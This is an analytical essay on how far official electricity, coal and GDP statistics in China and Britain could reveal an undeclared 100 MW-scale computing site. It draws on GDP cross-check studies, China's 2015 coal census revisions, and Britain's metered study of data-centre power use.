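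Their data covered 27 provinces or groups of provinces from 2004 to 2013. For each one they added up the brightness of every square kilometre on a scale from 0 to 63. They then estimated this equation, with every quantity except the two effects and the error in logarithms:

lights = province effect + year effect + b₁ × electricity + b₂ × rail freight + b₃ × loans + error

The year effect removes anything that changed across the whole country at once, such as the launch of a more sensitive satellite in 2010. What remains is a comparison between provinces. If the errors in the lights are unrelated to the errors in the other series, the best weight for each indicator is proportional to its coefficient:

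weight of indicator k = bₖ / (b₁ + b₂ + b₃)

The coefficients were 0.153 for electricity, 0.035 for freight and 0.275 for loans. They add up to 0.463, so electricity gets 33% of the weight, freight 8% and loans 59%.

The assumption about errors is weakest for electricity, because lamps run on it. A province that put up more street lights would use more electricity and give off more light without producing more of anything else. Clark and colleagues tried two corrections. A moderate one reduced the weight of electricity somewhat. An extreme one, which treated the whole link between electricity and lights as spurious, made the coefficient for electricity sharply negative. Both corrections gave loans more weight and raised the estimate of growth.

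The estimate depends heavily on the weights. At the end of 2015, when many analysts thought China was in serious trouble, Li's indicators with equal weights implied growth of 6.3%, just under the official 6.6% (both are logarithmic growth rates; the official figure is usually given as 6.8%). The new weights raised the estimate to 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.1% to 9.2%. Freight had collapsed that year while bank lending had kept growing steadily. On the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, the same authors wrote that growth since 2012 had never been appreciably lower than the official rate and had been higher in many years.

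But they had scaled their index to match official GDP growth between 2005 and 2012, so any exaggeration in those years would have carried over into their estimates. Henderson, Storeygard and Weil had earlier used night lights too, but they estimated the link between light and output using data from 188 countries. Owyang and Shell report that this method puts China's growth between 1992 and 2006 at about 57%, compared with an official figure of about 122%. Much of the disagreement is about which years' or countries' GDP figures to trust.

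### A case for slower growth

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*, came to the opposite conclusion from Clark and colleagues. They noted that local governments collect most of the data for China's GDP, and that local officials win rewards for meeting growth targets. From the mid-2000s the provinces' GDP figures added up to about 5% more than the national total, because the National Bureau of Statistics in Beijing marked them down. Chen and colleagues asked whether it had marked them down enough.

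Their main test compared growth in value-added tax revenue with the growth that the bureau reported in the sectors paying the tax. Firms pay this tax on the difference between their sales and the cost of what they buy from other firms. The two growth rates agreed fairly well until 2007 or 2008 and then diverged. The researchers estimate that growth from 2010 to 2016 was 1.8 percentage points a year below the official rate. Over six years, that gap would leave the economy about a tenth smaller than the government reported.

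Their second test used electricity consumption, along with night lights, tax revenue, rail cargo, exports and imports. They estimated how local GDP had moved with these indicators before 2008 and used that relationship to predict GDP afterwards. The results also suggested that the bureau's corrections had become too small. Across provinces, the two tests implied similar adjustments.

Two choices probably explain much of the gap between this result and the one from Clark and colleagues. Bank loans, which drove the higher estimate, are not among the indicators that Chen and colleagues list. And if the exaggeration began around 2008, as Chen and colleagues argue, the official figures were already inflated for about half of the 2005–2012 period that Clark and colleagues used for scaling. The Chen result is harder to reconcile with the one from Fernald and colleagues, who took their pattern almost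 entirely from the years before the exaggeration and still found nothing unusual up to 2012.

An analyst looking for a hidden load would face the same problem, because the baseline would include any site that was already running in the years used to set it.

### Services, efficiency and the figures for 2025

The usual objection to this check is that electricity use follows heavy industry, which is a shrinking part of the Chinese economy. Services made up about 42% of GDP when Li spoke to the ambassador and more than half by the end of 2015. Peter Cai, writing for Australia's Lowy Institute, quotes the economist Nicholas Lardy, who argued that growing demand for health care, education and entertainment creates little or no demand for electric power. As premier, Li himself wrote in *The Economist* that power consumption, rail cargo and bank credit had become less relevant.

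In the first quarter of 2015, China's electricity consumption grew by only 0.8% while official GDP growth was around 7%, according to Resilience's *Chinese energy figures suggest much slower growth than advertised*. A slump in steel and cement could explain much of the gap, since those industries use a lot of power for each yuan of output.

Policy can also break the link between electricity use and GDP. Quartz notes that provincial leaders trying to meet energy-saving targets before 2010 sometimes cut off the power, which lowered actual consumption for reasons that had little to do with demand.

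Economists have answered the objection by adding indicators and re-estimating the weights. The 2015 index from the San Francisco group includes retail sales, which respond to consumer spending, and Clark and colleagues gave freight very little weight. These changes help, but they also make electricity only one of several inputs. Such an index can be a good guide to GDP even when the electricity series contains a sizeable error, because the other series make up for it.

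The link between electricity use and GDP is shifting again, because much of the growth in electricity use now comes from outside industry. China used 10,368.2 TWh in 2025, up 5% on the year before, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). Official GDP also grew by 5%. CGTN's *China's power consumption hits record 10.4 trillion kWh in 2025* (2026) reports that consumption rose by 8.2% in services and 6.3% in households, which together accounted for about half of the growth in electricity use.

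Lardy's remark about services no longer holds. Electricity use in services is now growing faster than in the rest of the economy, and households that run their air conditioners for longer use more power but add little to GDP. An economist who still used the 2015 ratios would therefore tend to overestimate growth. This may explain why the Li Keqiang index runs above official GDP in a more recent chart in Macrobond's *Assessing China's economic health beyond GDP*, though Macrobond, a data vendor, interprets the chart as a possible sign of a stronger economy. CSIS found no radical divergence between the index and official GDP after early 2020.

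If a supplier reported a Chinese data centre's electricity use in the ordinary way, that use would also count under services, a category already growing by 8.2% a year.

### The same errors in gigawatts

China's electricity consumption in 2025 averaged about 1,184 GW. One per cent of that is 11.8 GW, or 104 TWh a year, which would supply 118 sites of 100 MW each, or about nine million H100s, not counting the power used for cooling.

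The next table converts economists' disagreements about GDP growth into electricity, assuming that each percentage point of GDP growth goes with a percentage point of growth in electricity use. This was true in 2025 but badly wrong in 2015, so the figures are only a rough guide to scale. One percentage point of growth equals 11.3 GW, based on the previous year's consumption.

| Quantity | Percentage | Average load |
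|---|---|---|
| One 100 MW site | 0.008% of consumption | 0.1 GW |
| Range covered by a growth rate rounded to one decimal place | 0.1 points | 1.1 GW |
| Shortfall in annual growth estimated by Chen and colleagues | 1.8 points | 20 GW |
| Full width of Clark and colleagues' 95% interval for late 2015 | 2.1 points | 24 GW |
| Growth in consumption during 2025 | 5% | 56 GW |

Rounding alone would hide a 500 MW data centre in the growth rate of electricity use. The published total has enough digits to show one, since 0.1 TWh a year is only 11 MW of average load, but the extra digits don't make the total accurate.

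Economists studying GDP can tolerate errors of this size, because a two-point gap between electricity growth and output growth is informative when a country reports growth of 7%. Someone looking for a 100 MW site would need a comparison more than a hundred times finer. Using provincial data would help a little, but mainland China's 31 provincial-level divisions have an average load of about 38 GW, and 100 MW is only about 0.3% of that.

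### Whether to trust the electricity figures

The GDP check depends on the electricity figures being more accurate than the GDP figures, and there are decent reasons to think they are. A Heritage Foundation analyst wrote that Beijing could hardly fail to count large amounts of power production, whereas lending often took place outside the banks. According to Resilience, the energy analyst David Fridley considers Chinese electricity consumption data quite reliable and says that revisions have been minor.

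Not everyone agrees. The Heritage Foundation's earlier *China Gets Greener?* states in its title that neither power nor growth data "can be trusted". CSIS interviewed 15 economists, and only one endorsed the Li Keqiang index. Some of the others thought officials could manipulate it too, and one said this happens to any index once it becomes popular. Chinese state media now describe electricity as a barometer of the economy, as in Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026). This coverage gives officials a reason to care what the number is.

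Even so, the check worked reasonably well for a time because the officials who wanted to exaggerate GDP had little reason to adjust the power data to match. A government hiding a large computing site would need to falsify the electricity figure itself, and it could read the same published methods as everyone else. A search for a hidden load therefore has to begin by doubting the electricity data, which the economists took more or less as given.

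Economists can also ignore errors that stay the same. If Chinese statisticians left out 2% of consumption every year, the growth rate would be unchanged, so the GDP check would work just as well. But the missing 2% would be about 24 GW, the kind of omission that a search for undeclared loads is meant to find.

An analyst could in principle reverse the check by using GDP and other indicators to predict China's electricity use and treating any use above the prediction as suspicious. This could catch a site only if the published figures included its consumption, perhaps under a false heading. The prediction would also be subject to the errors in the table above, and exaggerated GDP would make it too high. If officials overstated growth by 1.8 points and the analyst believed them, the prediction would be about 20 GW too high after a single year, enough to hide a very large undeclared load.

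The most convincing parts of the GDP studies used evidence from outside the Chinese government: trading partners' records and satellite images of lights at night. Both are hard to apply to undeclared industrial load. Customs records can show shipments of chips or turbines, but they do not measure electricity use. Data centres use a great deal of electricity and give off little light, so recorded consumption might grow faster than the lights in a province with many of them, but aluminium smelters would have the same effect.

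*Quality of China's Official Statistics* (Plekhanov, 2017) reviewed 88 English-language studies published between 2000 and 2015. Of these, 68 per cent were critical in their conclusions, and about a third raised the possibility of deliberate manipulation. But Plekhanov judged it almost impossible to prove falsification from public data, because outsiders cannot collect the figures again themselves.

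## Revisions to China's energy statistics

Outsiders cannot collect China's energy data again, but the Chinese government runs a national economic census every five years. In 2015 its statisticians used census results to add hundreds of millions of tonnes of coal to the consumption they had recorded for earlier years. Thousands of factories had been burning coal that nobody had counted. Both the old and revised figures survive, so analysts can check how much of the missing coal could have been noticed before the revision.

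### How the figures are made and when they appear

The National Energy Administration publishes electricity consumption every month under four broad headings: farming, industry and construction, services, and households. The National Bureau of Statistics publishes monthly generation, but only for industrial firms "above the designated size" (*Energy Production in October 2025*, 2025), which currently means annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan, or about $3 million. A 100 MW power station selling all its output would earn far more than that, but the cut-off excludes small producers such as households with solar panels.

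An analyst cannot calculate a monthly statistical difference by subtracting one series from the other, because they cover different things. China News Service's *国家能源局:2013年中国全社会用电量同比增长7.5%* (2014) gave the first official total for 2013 consumption as 5,322 TWh, about 820 TWh more than the IEA's figure for final consumption that year, so the Chinese total must also include most of the losses in the wires and the power stations' own use. If an unmetered site raised losses, the National Energy Administration would publish a higher consumption figure with no sign that part of it was unexplained.

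The National Bureau of Statistics bases its full energy account on a survey. According to *能源统计调查制度主要内容*, its outline of the survey rules for 2025 and 2026, larger industrial and retail firms report online. Each province compiles its own energy balance and sends it to Beijing for review. Between censuses, statisticians only sample smaller firms, according to *China's coal consumption and CO2 emissions* (2016) from the environmental news site Dialogue Earth.

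| Figure | Publisher | Date of publication | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly generation, larger firms | Bureau of Statistics | October 2025: 15 November 2025 | 15 days |
| Monthly consumption by broad sector | Energy Administration | October 2026: 23 November 2026 | 23 days |
| Annual consumption by broad sector | Energy Administration | 2025: mid-January 2026 | Under 3 weeks |
| Preliminary annual energy figures | Bureau of Statistics | 2025: 28 February 2026 | 2 months |
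| Summary of annual statistics | Bureau of Statistics | Usually May | 5 months |
| General statistical yearbook | Bureau of Statistics | Usually September or October | 9–10 months |
| Energy yearbook with full national and provincial balances | Bureau of Statistics | 2013: 1 August 2015 | 19 months |

The energy yearbook normally comes out around the end of the year after the one it covers, somewhat faster than the 2013 edition did. Until then the annual figures are provisional. In June 2026 the National Bureau of Statistics still marked its 2025 energy total as preliminary.

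### The heading that holds data centres

In 2025 the Energy Administration's releases highlighted "information transmission, software and information technology services", a category that includes telephone networks and software companies as well as data centres. An English version of the annual release on GMTEight, a financial news site, puts the category's growth at 17.0% for the year. Gov.cn (2026) reported growth of more than 30% in a narrower branch, internet and related services.

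By the autumn of 2026 the National Energy Administration was also giving a figure for a smaller branch, "internet data services", the closest the monthly statistics come to a line for data centres. Xinhua's *Power use surges in China's EV charging, data service sectors in October* (2026) reports that the branch used 9.9 TWh in October, an average load of 13.3 GW and 34.7% more than a year earlier. The administration's *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026) gives a total of 89.2 TWh for the first ten months.

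Internet data services is a much better category in which to look for a data centre than services as a whole. A 100 MW site uses 74 GWh in October, which is 0.04% of what the whole service sector used and 0.75% of internet data services. But the agency rounds its figures to the nearest 0.1 TWh, equivalent to an average load of 134 MW over the month, so the site's consumption would be smaller than one unit of the last published digit. Adding the site would have raised the October growth rate from 34.7% to 35.7%, and nobody can predict the growth of a sector expanding that fast to within one percentage point.

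A hidden site would appear under this heading only if its electricity supplier classified it there. The electricity used by a bank's or ministry's own computers may well be recorded under banking or government.

### The coal that the census found

Coal balances have a statistical difference too. David Fridley of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory told the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, that China's rose from 55 million tonnes (Mt) in 2009 to 274 Mt in 2012. NRDC (2015) quotes him as saying that the increase was one reason for collecting energy data at the lowest local level in the census covering 2013. Before 2009, statisticians had only estimated energy use below the county level.

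The bureau published the results with little explanation. Signs of a revision appeared in its statistical summary in May 2015, and that September *Recent statistical revisions suggest higher historical coal consumption in China*, by the US Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2015), drew attention to them. The detailed figures were in the energy yearbook, which Dialogue Earth (2015) dates to 1 August. The story reached a wide audience in November, when Buckley's New York Times article *China Burns Much More Coal Than Reported, Complicating Climate Talks* (2015) reported that China had been burning up to 17% more coal a year than it had disclosed.

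The 17% correction, the largest for any single year, is measured in tonnes. Because the energy in a tonne of coal varies, climate researchers prefer to measure the energy. According to *Uncertainties around reductions in China's coal use and CO2 emissions* (Korsbakken, Peters and Andrew, 2016), the bureau raised its energy-based figures for coal use by 13.6% for 2013 and by 12 to 14% for every year since 2005. The increase for 2000 to 2013 as a whole was 9.5%. The figures for oil and gas changed by no more than a few per cent in any year.

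The IEA's *Special data release with revisions for People's Republic of China* (2015) shows China's 2012 energy account before and after the revisions. It gives the statistical difference a minus sign when supply exceeds recorded use, but the table below shows it as a positive number.

| China's coal in 2012, Mt | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | 3,686 | 3,917 | +231 |
| Used in power stations, coking plants and other conversion | 2,554 | 2,680 | +126 |
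| Energy industry's own use | 112 | 139 | +27 |
| Final consumption | 748 | 1,031 | +283 |
| of which industry | 548 | 757 | +209 |
| Statistical difference | 272 | 68 | −204 |

Recorded use rose by 436 Mt. About 204 Mt of this had already appeared as the statistical difference, and the bureau now assigned most of it to industry. The other 231 Mt had been missing from both supply and use, so no one could have found it by comparing the two. The growing statistical difference was a correct sign that something was wrong, but it accounted for less than half of the missing use.

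The vast majority of the coal missing from the supply figures probably came from small illegal mines that the government had been trying to close, according to an analysis by the research firm Bloomberg New Energy Finance that NRDC summarises. Many mines had also stopped reporting their output in the late 1990s after being ordered to shut, which would help to explain the apparent fall in coal use that Rawski compared with GDP.

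The buyers of the additional coal were largely factories outside the power industry. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 80% of the extra industrial demand to sectors such as petrochemicals and textiles. Ayaka Jones of the EIA, in an interview with Buckley, pointed to coal chemicals, cement and coking coal for steel. She said the correction for power generation was much smaller, and Bloomberg's analysts found that the bureau had lowered its figures for the power sector's coal use between 2000 and 2012 by 6.3% in total. Power stations are large and few, and their owners keep records of the fuel they buy, whereas many small factories had no such records or no one qualified to fill in the forms.

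An error of this size could hide the coal burned by a data centre that runs on its own generators. Based on the IEA's figures, Chinese power stations burned about 0.48 kg of coal per kilowatt-hour in 2012, so a 100 MW site would need roughly 425,000 tonnes a year. The upward revision to recorded coal use for 2012 would have fuelled about a thousand such sites. According to Fridley, supply and use differed by only 6 million tonnes in the revised balance for 2013, which would still have been enough for 14 sites.

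A census can therefore find energy use that the regular surveys miss, but it takes a long time. The previous census covered 2008. If a small factory opened in January 2009 and the annual samples missed it, statisticians would first have counted its coal for 2013 and published the result in August 2015, more than six and a half years after it opened. Even then, they published only totals for each fuel and sector. They revised the years between 2000 and 2012 by extrapolating backwards, without collecting new data, so the new series cannot show when a particular user started.

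A large secret site would also be missing for a different reason. The bureau overlooked the factories because they were small and numerous, but any firm using 100 MW would be big enough to have to report regularly. If it were missing from the statistics, someone would probably have arranged that, and could also keep it out of the census.

### Two totals for one country

Three years before the coal revision, *The gigatonne gap in China's carbon dioxide inventories* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2012) reported another sign of problems in the country's energy statistics. China publishes a national energy balance and one for each of 30 provinces, and the provincial balances should add up to the national one. The researchers calculated emissions from 18 types of fuel in each set of balances, using the same emission factors, then added emissions from making cement and compared the totals for 1997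 to 2010.

China's carbon dioxide emissions for 2010 come to 7,693 Mt when calculated from the national energy balance and 9,084 Mt when calculated from the provincial balances. The gap of about 1,400 Mt was roughly Japan's annual emissions. It was 18% of the national figure, compared with 10% in 2003 and 5% in 2004. Coal accounted for 71% of the gap. The provinces reported 747 Mt more raw coal use than the national balance did, mainly in manufacturing and in coal washing, which removes impurities before use.

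The bureau said the national and provincial totals differed because the provinces used different factors to convert fuels into a standard unit of energy. Guan and colleagues pointed out that this would not explain why the totals for coal in tonnes also differed, by 24%. They suggested that one cause was poor record-keeping at small mines and washing plants. In 2009 the provinces together reported using 522 Mt more raw coal than they had available. Politics may have been another cause. Local officials had a reason to exaggerate energy use to match exaggerated GDP, while the central government had promised to improve energy efficiency by 20% and so benefited from a low national figure.

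In 2015 the bureau raised the national figures until they were closer to the old provincial totals than to the old national ones, which was evidence against the idea that the provinces were mostly exaggerating. Korsbakken and colleagues found that the gap between provincial and national coal consumption, which had been 24% in 2012, almost disappeared for 2013. For earlier years it shrank but remained, because the bureau did not revise the provincial figures. The agreement for 2013 might reflect better data. Dialogue Earth notes that officials might also have adjusted their method to make the numbers match, and nobody outside the bureau knows how they did the calculation.

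Evidence that the gap has stayed closed is weaker. *China daily CO2 emission estimates 2019-2025* (2026) compares two sets of provincial emissions estimates for 2019 to 2022 but cautions that both may draw on the same official activity data. If they do, they could agree closely even if both were wrong.

Some researchers avoid the problem by calculating "apparent consumption", which is production plus net imports minus any increase in stocks, instead of using the consumption surveys. *New dynamics of energy use and CO2 emissions in China* (2018) estimates that the production and trade data are accurate to within 2%, and its results for total energy range from 3% below to 2% above the government's revised figures. The method works for a country's total, but it cannot show who used the energy. It would also have missed the illegal mines for as long as their output was missing from the production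 figures.

### How far to trust a first estimate

In February 2015 the bureau announced that coal consumption had fallen by 2.9% in 2014, the first drop since the boom of the early 2000s began. The IEA used the figure to estimate that China's carbon dioxide emissions had fallen by about 1.5%. Korsbakken and colleagues showed that this was premature, because the bureau had counted tonnes and the coal that China burned in 2014 contained more energy per tonne than the coal it burned in 2013. Measured by energy, coal use had risen by 0.06%, and they estimated that emissions had grown by 0.8%. After two more revisions, the bureau reported that coal use measured by energy had fallen by 0.7%, and Dialogue Earth estimated that emissions had grown by 0.5%.

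They then compared successive official versions of each year's growth rate. The bureau had raised its estimates of the level of coal energy use by 5 to 15% in the last two censuses, but its later corrections to annual growth between 2001 and 2013 averaged only 0.38 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.93 and a maximum of 4.9. Surveys that miss the same small factories every year produce a constant error, which can be ignored when checking GDP.

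Someone looking for an undeclared load can ignore these revisions up to a point, because a site that starts up between two years changes the growth rate, and early estimates of growth are more reliable than early estimates of the level. But a standard deviation of 0.93 percentage points, applied to China's coal use in 2012, is about 36 Mt, enough to fuel about 85 coal-fired sites of 100 MW each.

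### Revisions to electricity in megawatts

The census hardly changed the electricity figures. RWMC's *中国のエネルギー情勢*, a web page from a Japanese nuclear-waste research centre, preserves the IEA's earlier figure for China's final electricity consumption in 2012, 4,128,133 GWh. The release after the census put it at 4,128,095 GWh, which is 38 GWh lower, equivalent to an average load of 4 MW. The IEA's figure for 2011 rose by 44 GWh, or 5 MW. In the same revision, final consumption of coal in 2012 rose by 38%. A small number of grid companies meter the electricity, so the missing factories were presumably already in the electricity accounts.

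The electricity balance in the IEA's release also has a very small statistical difference. In 2012 supply exceeded recorded use by 526 GWh, an average of 60 MW in a country with an average load of 567,000 MW. That 0.01% gap is too small for two independent sets of measurements on this scale. Britain's difference can reach 0.5% even after its statisticians have adjusted the demand figures. Chinese statisticians probably calculate at least one item in the balance by subtraction. A 100 MW site missing from the consumption records would then end up in that item, instead of more than doubling the statistical difference.

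Changes between the first and later versions of a figure are larger. The Energy Administration and the China Electricity Council, the power industry's association, publish each new total with a growth rate. Dividing the total by one plus the growth rate gives the figure they now use for the year before. JEPIC's *中国：2014年の消費電力量、前年比3.8％増* (2015), a Japanese summary of the council's figures, gives 666.0 TWh for services in 2014, up 6.4%. That implies 625.9 TWh for 2013, down from 627.3 TWh in the first official figure. Industry and construction were revised up, and the national total stayed about the same. The same comparison for October 2025 uses the first figures in CCTV's *10.4%、新高!从10月份用电量增速看经济发展积极信号 新增长点涌现* and the growth rates published a year later.

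| Figure | Change from first version | Average load |
|---|---|---|
| IEA final consumption in 2012, before and after the census | −0.04 TWh | 4 MW |
| Services, 2013 | About −1.4 TWh | 155 MW |
| Services, October 2025 | About +0.3 TWh in the month | 450 MW |
| Industry and construction, 2013 | About +5.7 TWh | 650 MW |
| National total for 2013, first Chinese figure and IEA's later one | +103 TWh | 11,800 MW |
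| Generation in 2014, first Chinese figure and IEA's later one | +133 TWh | 15,200 MW |

The three figures for individual sectors could be up to 50% too high or too low, because the growth rates have only one decimal place. Some of the changes may also come from officials moving customers between categories. Even so, both changes to services, the sector that includes data centres, were larger than a 100 MW load.

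The last two rows compare figures from different organisations. RWMC's *中国のエネルギー情勢* (2016) gives the IEA's later total for 2014 generation as 5,679 TWh, while the Electricity Council's first figure was 5,546 TWh. The IEA's total may include small or privately owned plants that the council left out. If so, much of the gap is a difference in coverage, not a correction. Those plants could include a data centre's own generators, and the 2014 gap of 133 TWh equals the annual use of about 152 sites drawing 100 MW continuously.

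## Data centres in the electricity statistics of Britain and Ireland

Britain is a better place than China to see how much a carefully kept electricity balance could hide, because British statisticians publish their procedure for making the figures agree in some detail and Chinese statisticians do not explain theirs. British data centres also provide a test, because they increased their electricity use by about 40% between 2020 and 2024 while the official balance had no line for them, and in 2026 the energy department searched its meter records to find out what they had used. Ireland's statistics office has made a similar count going back to 2015.

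### The British statistical difference in megawatts

Martin reports in *Chapter 5* of the Digest of UK Energy Statistics (DUKES) for 2026 that the United Kingdom used 323.0 TWh of electricity in 2025, including losses and the power stations' own use. The UK government's normal range for the statistical difference is 0.5% of demand either way, which is about 1.6 TWh, or an average load of 184 MW. A 100 MW data centre running all year would use 0.27% of UK demand, so the difference could stay within that range even if the site were missing from the consumption records. If the difference started at the bottom of the range, it would take an extra 369 MW of unrecorded load to push it past the top.

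The actual difference between recorded supply and recorded use can be much smaller than the limit. DUKES (2016) gives a difference of −49 thousand tonnes of oil equivalent for 2012, which is −0.57 TWh, or an average of −65 MW. Recorded use was therefore slightly higher than recorded supply. For 2025, Martin's figures are 293.6 TWh of generation, 29.7 TWh of net imports and 323.0 TWh of demand, which leave a difference of +0.3 TWh. This is an average of about 34 MW, but could be anywhere from 17 to 51 MW because the figures are rounded. A rough estimate for 2024, based on the growth rates in the same chapter, could be anywhere from zero to about 1 TWh because the rounding is so coarse.

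If a 100 MW site had been missing from the 2012 consumption records, the difference would have been +35 MW instead of −65 MW. That is almost exactly the 2025 value, and it would have looked ordinary.

The published differences are small partly because statisticians adjust the demand figures first. If the usual adjustment of 5 to 7% applied to all final consumption, which was 275.5 TWh in 2025, it would be 13 to 19 TWh, or roughly 1,500 to 2,200 MW. That is around ten times the largest difference normally in the published balance.

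Much of the adjustment accounts for the sales that the survey of suppliers misses, which are about 4% of the total. The statisticians base their judgement partly on industrial output, labour productivity and how cold the weather was, none of which would reveal a new data centre that its supplier had left out of the returns.

### What the surveys pick up, and when

The department sends its monthly survey to suppliers with more than 0.1% of the market. That share of final consumption is about 0.28 TWh a year, or 31 MW. A company that supplied only one 100 MW data centre would have about 0.3% of the market, so it should receive the survey. A company that supplied only a 25 MW site could be left out. The survey misses about 11 TWh of sales a year, or 1,250 MW.

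For the one supplier in ten that does not reply in a given month, the department takes the previous month's figure and scales it by the change that other suppliers reported. A newly opened data centre's consumption would be missing until the supplier sent its return. The department makes no such estimates in the annual survey.

The monthly form has only five headings: industry, services, households, other, and business customers that the supplier has not classified. The department divides the unclassified sales in the proportions that other companies report, so part of an unclassified data centre's electricity would be counted as industrial. On the annual form, suppliers report finer sectors and the number of customers in each, so a government statistician could notice that a sector had gained 876 GWh and a single customer.

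Suppliers misclassify some customers. They tend to overstate their sales to the iron and steel industry because they include companies that use steel but do not make it. The department detects the excess using separate figures for steelmakers from the Iron and Steel Statistics Bureau and moves it to other sectors, but it had no such check on data centres.

The supply figures are better, but they also include estimates. Companies outside the main group of power producers, including autogenerators, generated 60.7 TWh in 2025, about a fifth of the UK total. When an autogenerator misses a quarterly return, the department reuses its last one. For the annual figures, it estimates these plants' supply as a standard percentage of their generation, such as 96.6% for gas. A 1% error in the 60.7 TWh would be 0.6 TWh, or an average of 69 MW over the year.

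The fixed 0.3% that the department enters for theft now comes to roughly 0.9 TWh a year, or a little over 100 MW on average. Any theft above that would have to appear either in the losses that network companies report or in the statistical difference, where the UK government also puts other metering and accounting errors.

Britain's monthly electricity figures come out two months in arrears and its quarterly figures a quarter in arrears, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Energy Trends* (2013), a web page that the department updates every month. The update of 26 November 2026 therefore covered September. The annual digest follows in July, and each edition usually revises the previous two years. The figures for 2025 will be open to change until the summer of 2028.

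Readers can estimate the size of these revisions by comparing successive editions. DUKES (2024) has the first annual figure for 2023, and DUKES (2025) has the first figures for 2024. As with the Chinese totals, the growth rates in each new edition imply a revised figure for the year before.

| Figure | First published, TWh | A year later, TWh | Change | Average load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total demand, 2023 | 316.8 | About 317.4 | +0.6 | 70 MW |
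| Total demand, 2024 | 319.0 | About 319.2 | +0.2 | 20 MW |
| Final consumption, 2024 | 272.4 | About 270.9 | −1.5 | 170 MW |
| Household consumption, 2024 | 94.4 | About 93.8 | −0.6 | 70 MW |

The growth rates are given to one decimal place, so the later totals could be off by up to about 0.2 TWh, and the change in total demand for 2024 may be zero. The fall in final consumption is too large for rounding to explain. Since total demand hardly moved, the department must have shifted about 1.5 TWh from end users to losses or to the energy industry's own use. It may have changed a definition, because only the 2026 edition states explicitly that final consumption excludes fuel industries. The household figure may have fallen because of a new method for electric cars, in which the department estimates their consumption from mileage and subtracts most of it from households to avoid counting it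 twice.

Someone comparing editions would see a change as large as the electricity use of a 170 MW data centre, and would need to read the definitions closely to explain it.

### Finding data centres from their meters

DUKES counts data centres under post and telecommunications, within the commercial sector. In June 2026 the department redesigned its quarterly balance, which still has no separate line for data centres. Martin (2026) explains in *Improvements to electricity supply and consumption statistics* that electric road vehicles and railways now have separate lines.

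On the same day the department published a separate study of data centres, *Data centre electricity consumption in Great Britain, 2020 – 2024* (Shah, 2026). It estimates that they took 4.5 TWh from the grid in 2024, an average load of about 510 MW. This was 2% of the 249.2 TWh that all grid customers in Great Britain used. Data centre consumption had risen by 1.3 TWh, or 41%, from about 3.2 TWh in 2020, which added 148 MW to the average load.

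The 2026 digest, published a month later, misreports this result. It says that consumption was "up from 1.3 TWh in 2020", but 1.3 TWh was the size of the increase. If the digest were right, data centres would have added about 365 MW, two and a half times the real figure. Shah's regional figures rule this out, because data centres in Slough and London alone used about 1.8 TWh in 2020.

Shah began with another government department's list of colocation data centres, which rent space and power to other companies. He checked and extended it using operators' websites and industry directories. He also looked into electricity meters whose address and consumption suggested a data centre that was not yet on the list. He then matched meters to sites by hand, and found meters for 242 of the 259 data centres operating by 2024.

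Looking for suspicious meters comes closest to a search for an undeclared load, but the investigators could look up what stood at each address, and nobody there was trying to mislead them. The study does not report how many sites it added.

They still could not find the meters of 17 known data centres. Shah expects these to matter little to the total, as do sites missing from the list, which are likely to be small. Some meters also serve offices in the same building, which inflates the total. Addresses caused most of the trouble. A large campus may have several entrances, so different sources give it different addresses. Many meter records have no building number, only a company or building name that may be out of date.

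The study covers data centres that serve outside customers: colocation sites, managed hosting (where the operator also runs the equipment) and the very large sites of companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. It excludes "enterprise" data centres, which an organisation owns and uses for its internal computing. A government laboratory that trained AI models for its own use would arguably be excluded, as might a private company that kept its models to itself. The study counts only electricity from the grid, so it would leave out power from a site's own generators.

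Most of the data centres are small. The 242 sites averaged about 2 MW each, though their sizes vary widely. They are concentrated in a few places. In Slough, a town west of London, data centres used 1.3 TWh in 2024 (an average of 148 MW), twice as much as in 2020 and 65% of all the grid electricity used in the town. In neighbouring Hillingdon, they used 0.5 TWh, five times as much as in 2020 and 28% of the borough's total.

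Loads too small to notice in the national total are obvious in local authority totals. Great Britain has about 350 local authorities, and the average one used roughly 0.7 TWh in 2024. A single 100 MW data centre would more than double that. The department publishes local totals from the same meter records, so anyone can check them for sudden jumps. This makes them far better than the national balance for finding a metered site. A new factory could cause the same jump, but the analyst would have only one district to investigate.

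The rise may be gradual, though. In Slough much of the growth came from new data centres, but in Hillingdon it came mainly from sites that were already running in 2020 and used more power each year. Computing halls often fill up over several years. An analyst who looked only for a sudden jump between years could miss a load that grew gradually from 10 to 60 MW.

Nobody could have detected the 148 MW of data-centre growth from the national figures. Suppliers metered and billed it, so it had no effect on the statistical difference. It raised commercial consumption by an average of about 0.3 TWh a year. In 2025 the whole sector's consumption rose by about three times as much, 1.0 TWh, to 67.9 TWh, which Martin attributes to a colder first quarter.

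Even the new study combines Wales with the south-west of England for "disclosure reasons", because so few data centres operate there that a separate figure might reveal how much one company used. Such rules are normal in official statistics, but they hide large sites in areas with few others, where an outsider would most want a figure. The study is also slow. Its figures for 2024 appeared 18 months after the year ended, and the department plans to add 2025 during 2027.

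### Why other estimates are higher

Official bodies have published other totals for British data centres, which differ by a factor of nearly three for the same year. One comes from the same department and the same meters. For its regular statistics on business premises, the department takes the buildings classified as data centres in the tax authority's list for business property tax and matches them to meters with a computer program. This gives a total of 2.6 TWh for England and Wales in 2023, compared with Shah's 4.1 TWh.

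The gap of 1.5 TWh, or 171 MW, comes mostly from problems in matching names and addresses. A few sites use so much of the electricity that missing one or two can change the total considerably. The program used honest records. If the owner of a secret site had given the tax authority a false description of the building, nothing in the records would have led the program to select it.

The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Britain's grid, estimated that data centres used 7.6 TWh in 2023, based on their capacity and an assumption about how much of it they used. If NESO and Shah covered the same sites, the centres drew only 54% of what NESO assumed. Some of the gap may be due to enterprise data centres, which Shah leaves out. Operators commonly ask for a bigger connection than they need at first, so a site's rated capacity is a poor guide to its annual electricity use.

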